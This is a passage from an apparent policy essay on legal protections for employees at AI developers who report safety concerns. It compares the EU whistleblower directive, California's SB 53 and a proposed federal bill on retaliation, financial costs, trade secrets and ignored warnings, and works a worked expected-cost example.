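Under the European directive, an employee can go to a journalist if she has already reported to the authorities and they took no appropriate action in time, usually three months. She can also go straight to the press if she has reasonable grounds to think that the danger is imminent, or that the authorities would not act or could not protect her from retaliation. AIWI, which works on protections for AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to add a similar rule for cases where other reports have failed or would be futile, or where the danger is imminent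 and serious. Such a rule would resemble the last request in the "Right to Warn" letter, except that a court, rather than the company or the employee, would decide whether the conditions applied.

The row for evaluators is the most surprising, because developers now invite evaluators into their offices to look for this kind of problem. If the engineer tells METR that monitoring is too weak, she relies on her employer's permission, not a legal right.

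Legislators could fix this by also protecting staff who report to evaluators that the developer has already given access. Those evaluators have agreed to keep secrets, so the company would risk less than it does when an employee talks to the press. They might also understand the report better than a lawyer in the attorney general's office. A developer might respond by giving fewer evaluators access, which is a reason to combine the change with compulsory audits.

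### Proving why a company fired someone

Good whistleblower laws can reduce the need for staff to trust their managers, but they probably don't remove it. If an engineer knows that a court will give her job back, she doesn't have to believe that her managers are decent. But courts have to find out why a company dismissed someone, and companies rarely say that it was for raising a concern.

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who in the preceding weeks had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to her concerns. She denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues use the case to show how hard it is to prove retaliation.

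Meta faces a similar allegation. EIN Presswire's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026) reproduces a July 2026 letter in which Grassley asked about two employees whom the company had allegedly dismissed after they helped a Senate inquiry. The complaint he received described their performance reviews as consistently exemplary. If true, this is useful evidence, but it doesn't rule out that Meta later discovered real misconduct.

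The laws make retaliation easier to prove in different ways. Under SB 53, the employee has to show that her report probably contributed to the company's decision to act against her. The company then has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. The European directive goes further, because the employee only has to show that she made a report and then suffered harm. The court then presumes retaliation, and the employer has to justify its action.

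A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over evidence. A suit over OpenAI's 2026 dismissals, for example, could reveal how the company treated other staff who had done similar things.

### Reputation and money

A whistleblower who wins in court may still struggle to find another job in the field, because only a few companies train the most advanced models and their managers know each other. Grassley's bill would forbid employers from blacklisting former employees, but a hiring manager at another company who has heard that she is difficult can still ignore her application.

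Suppose that dismissal would cost an engineer $300,000 in pay while she looked for work, $1.2 million in shares she had not yet earned, and $500,000 in later earnings because other developers avoided her. If she sees a 10% chance of retaliation, her expected cost of reporting is

0.1 × $2,000,000 = $200,000

Suppose a law gives her a 40% chance of recovering the shares and double the lost pay. That chance is worth 0.4 × ($1,200,000 + $600,000) = $720,000, so dismissal now costs her $1.28 million on average, and her expected cost of reporting falls to $128,000. If fear of a lawsuit also makes the company half as likely to retaliate, her expected cost falls to $64,000. The law has then removed about two-thirds of the original cost, even though it does nothing about her reputation. A junior engineer would need this help, though a well-known researcher with several job offers may not.

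Some laws also pay whistleblowers. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives them between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in larger cases, which can make up for a ruined career. Grassley's bill includes no reward. Copying the commission's scheme would not help much unless the fines for AI companies were higher. 30% of SB 53's maximum fine is $300,000, far less than the nearly $2 million of equity Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

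### Trade secrets

An engineer who warns about a training run may have to explain how the model works, which could reveal trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who suspects a danger but not a violation may fall outside this protection. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to prevent the reports that the law covers, but it is less clear that a state law could defeat a federal trade-secret claim.

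A whistleblower can reduce the risk by describing the danger without copying documents, but her report will then be harder to check. The EU's whistleblower directive treats a disclosure of trade secrets as lawful if it meets the directive's other conditions. A federal law could do the same for confidential reports to the government, and companies would have little to fear from rivals as long as the government kept the secrets safe.

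### Small doubts and ignored warnings

The laws protect reports of grave dangers and broken rules, but most of what a safety team needs to hear is less dramatic. An engineer may suspect that someone set up a test wrongly, or that a result looks too good. She can't reasonably claim that 50 people will die, and she wouldn't consult a lawyer before mentioning her suspicion. The nurses Edmondson studied were deciding whether to admit similarly ordinary mistakes. A company learns about such mistakes only if its staff feel safe mentioning them.

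Law and trust can support each other. If an engineer knows that the company can't easily punish her for the most serious reports, she may more readily believe its promises about smaller ones. A company could weaken this effect by treating its hotline as the only proper place for bad news, because an ordinary question in a meeting would then start to look like an accusation.

Laws against retaliation also don't oblige anyone to act on a warning. NASA did not fire the engineers who asked for pictures of Columbia. The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees warned about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack, and that executives heard them and went ahead. SB 53 helps a little by requiring monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly reports to directors. Those intervals suit a slow investigation, but Columbia was in orbit for only 16 days, and a developer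 could finish a dangerous test in less time.
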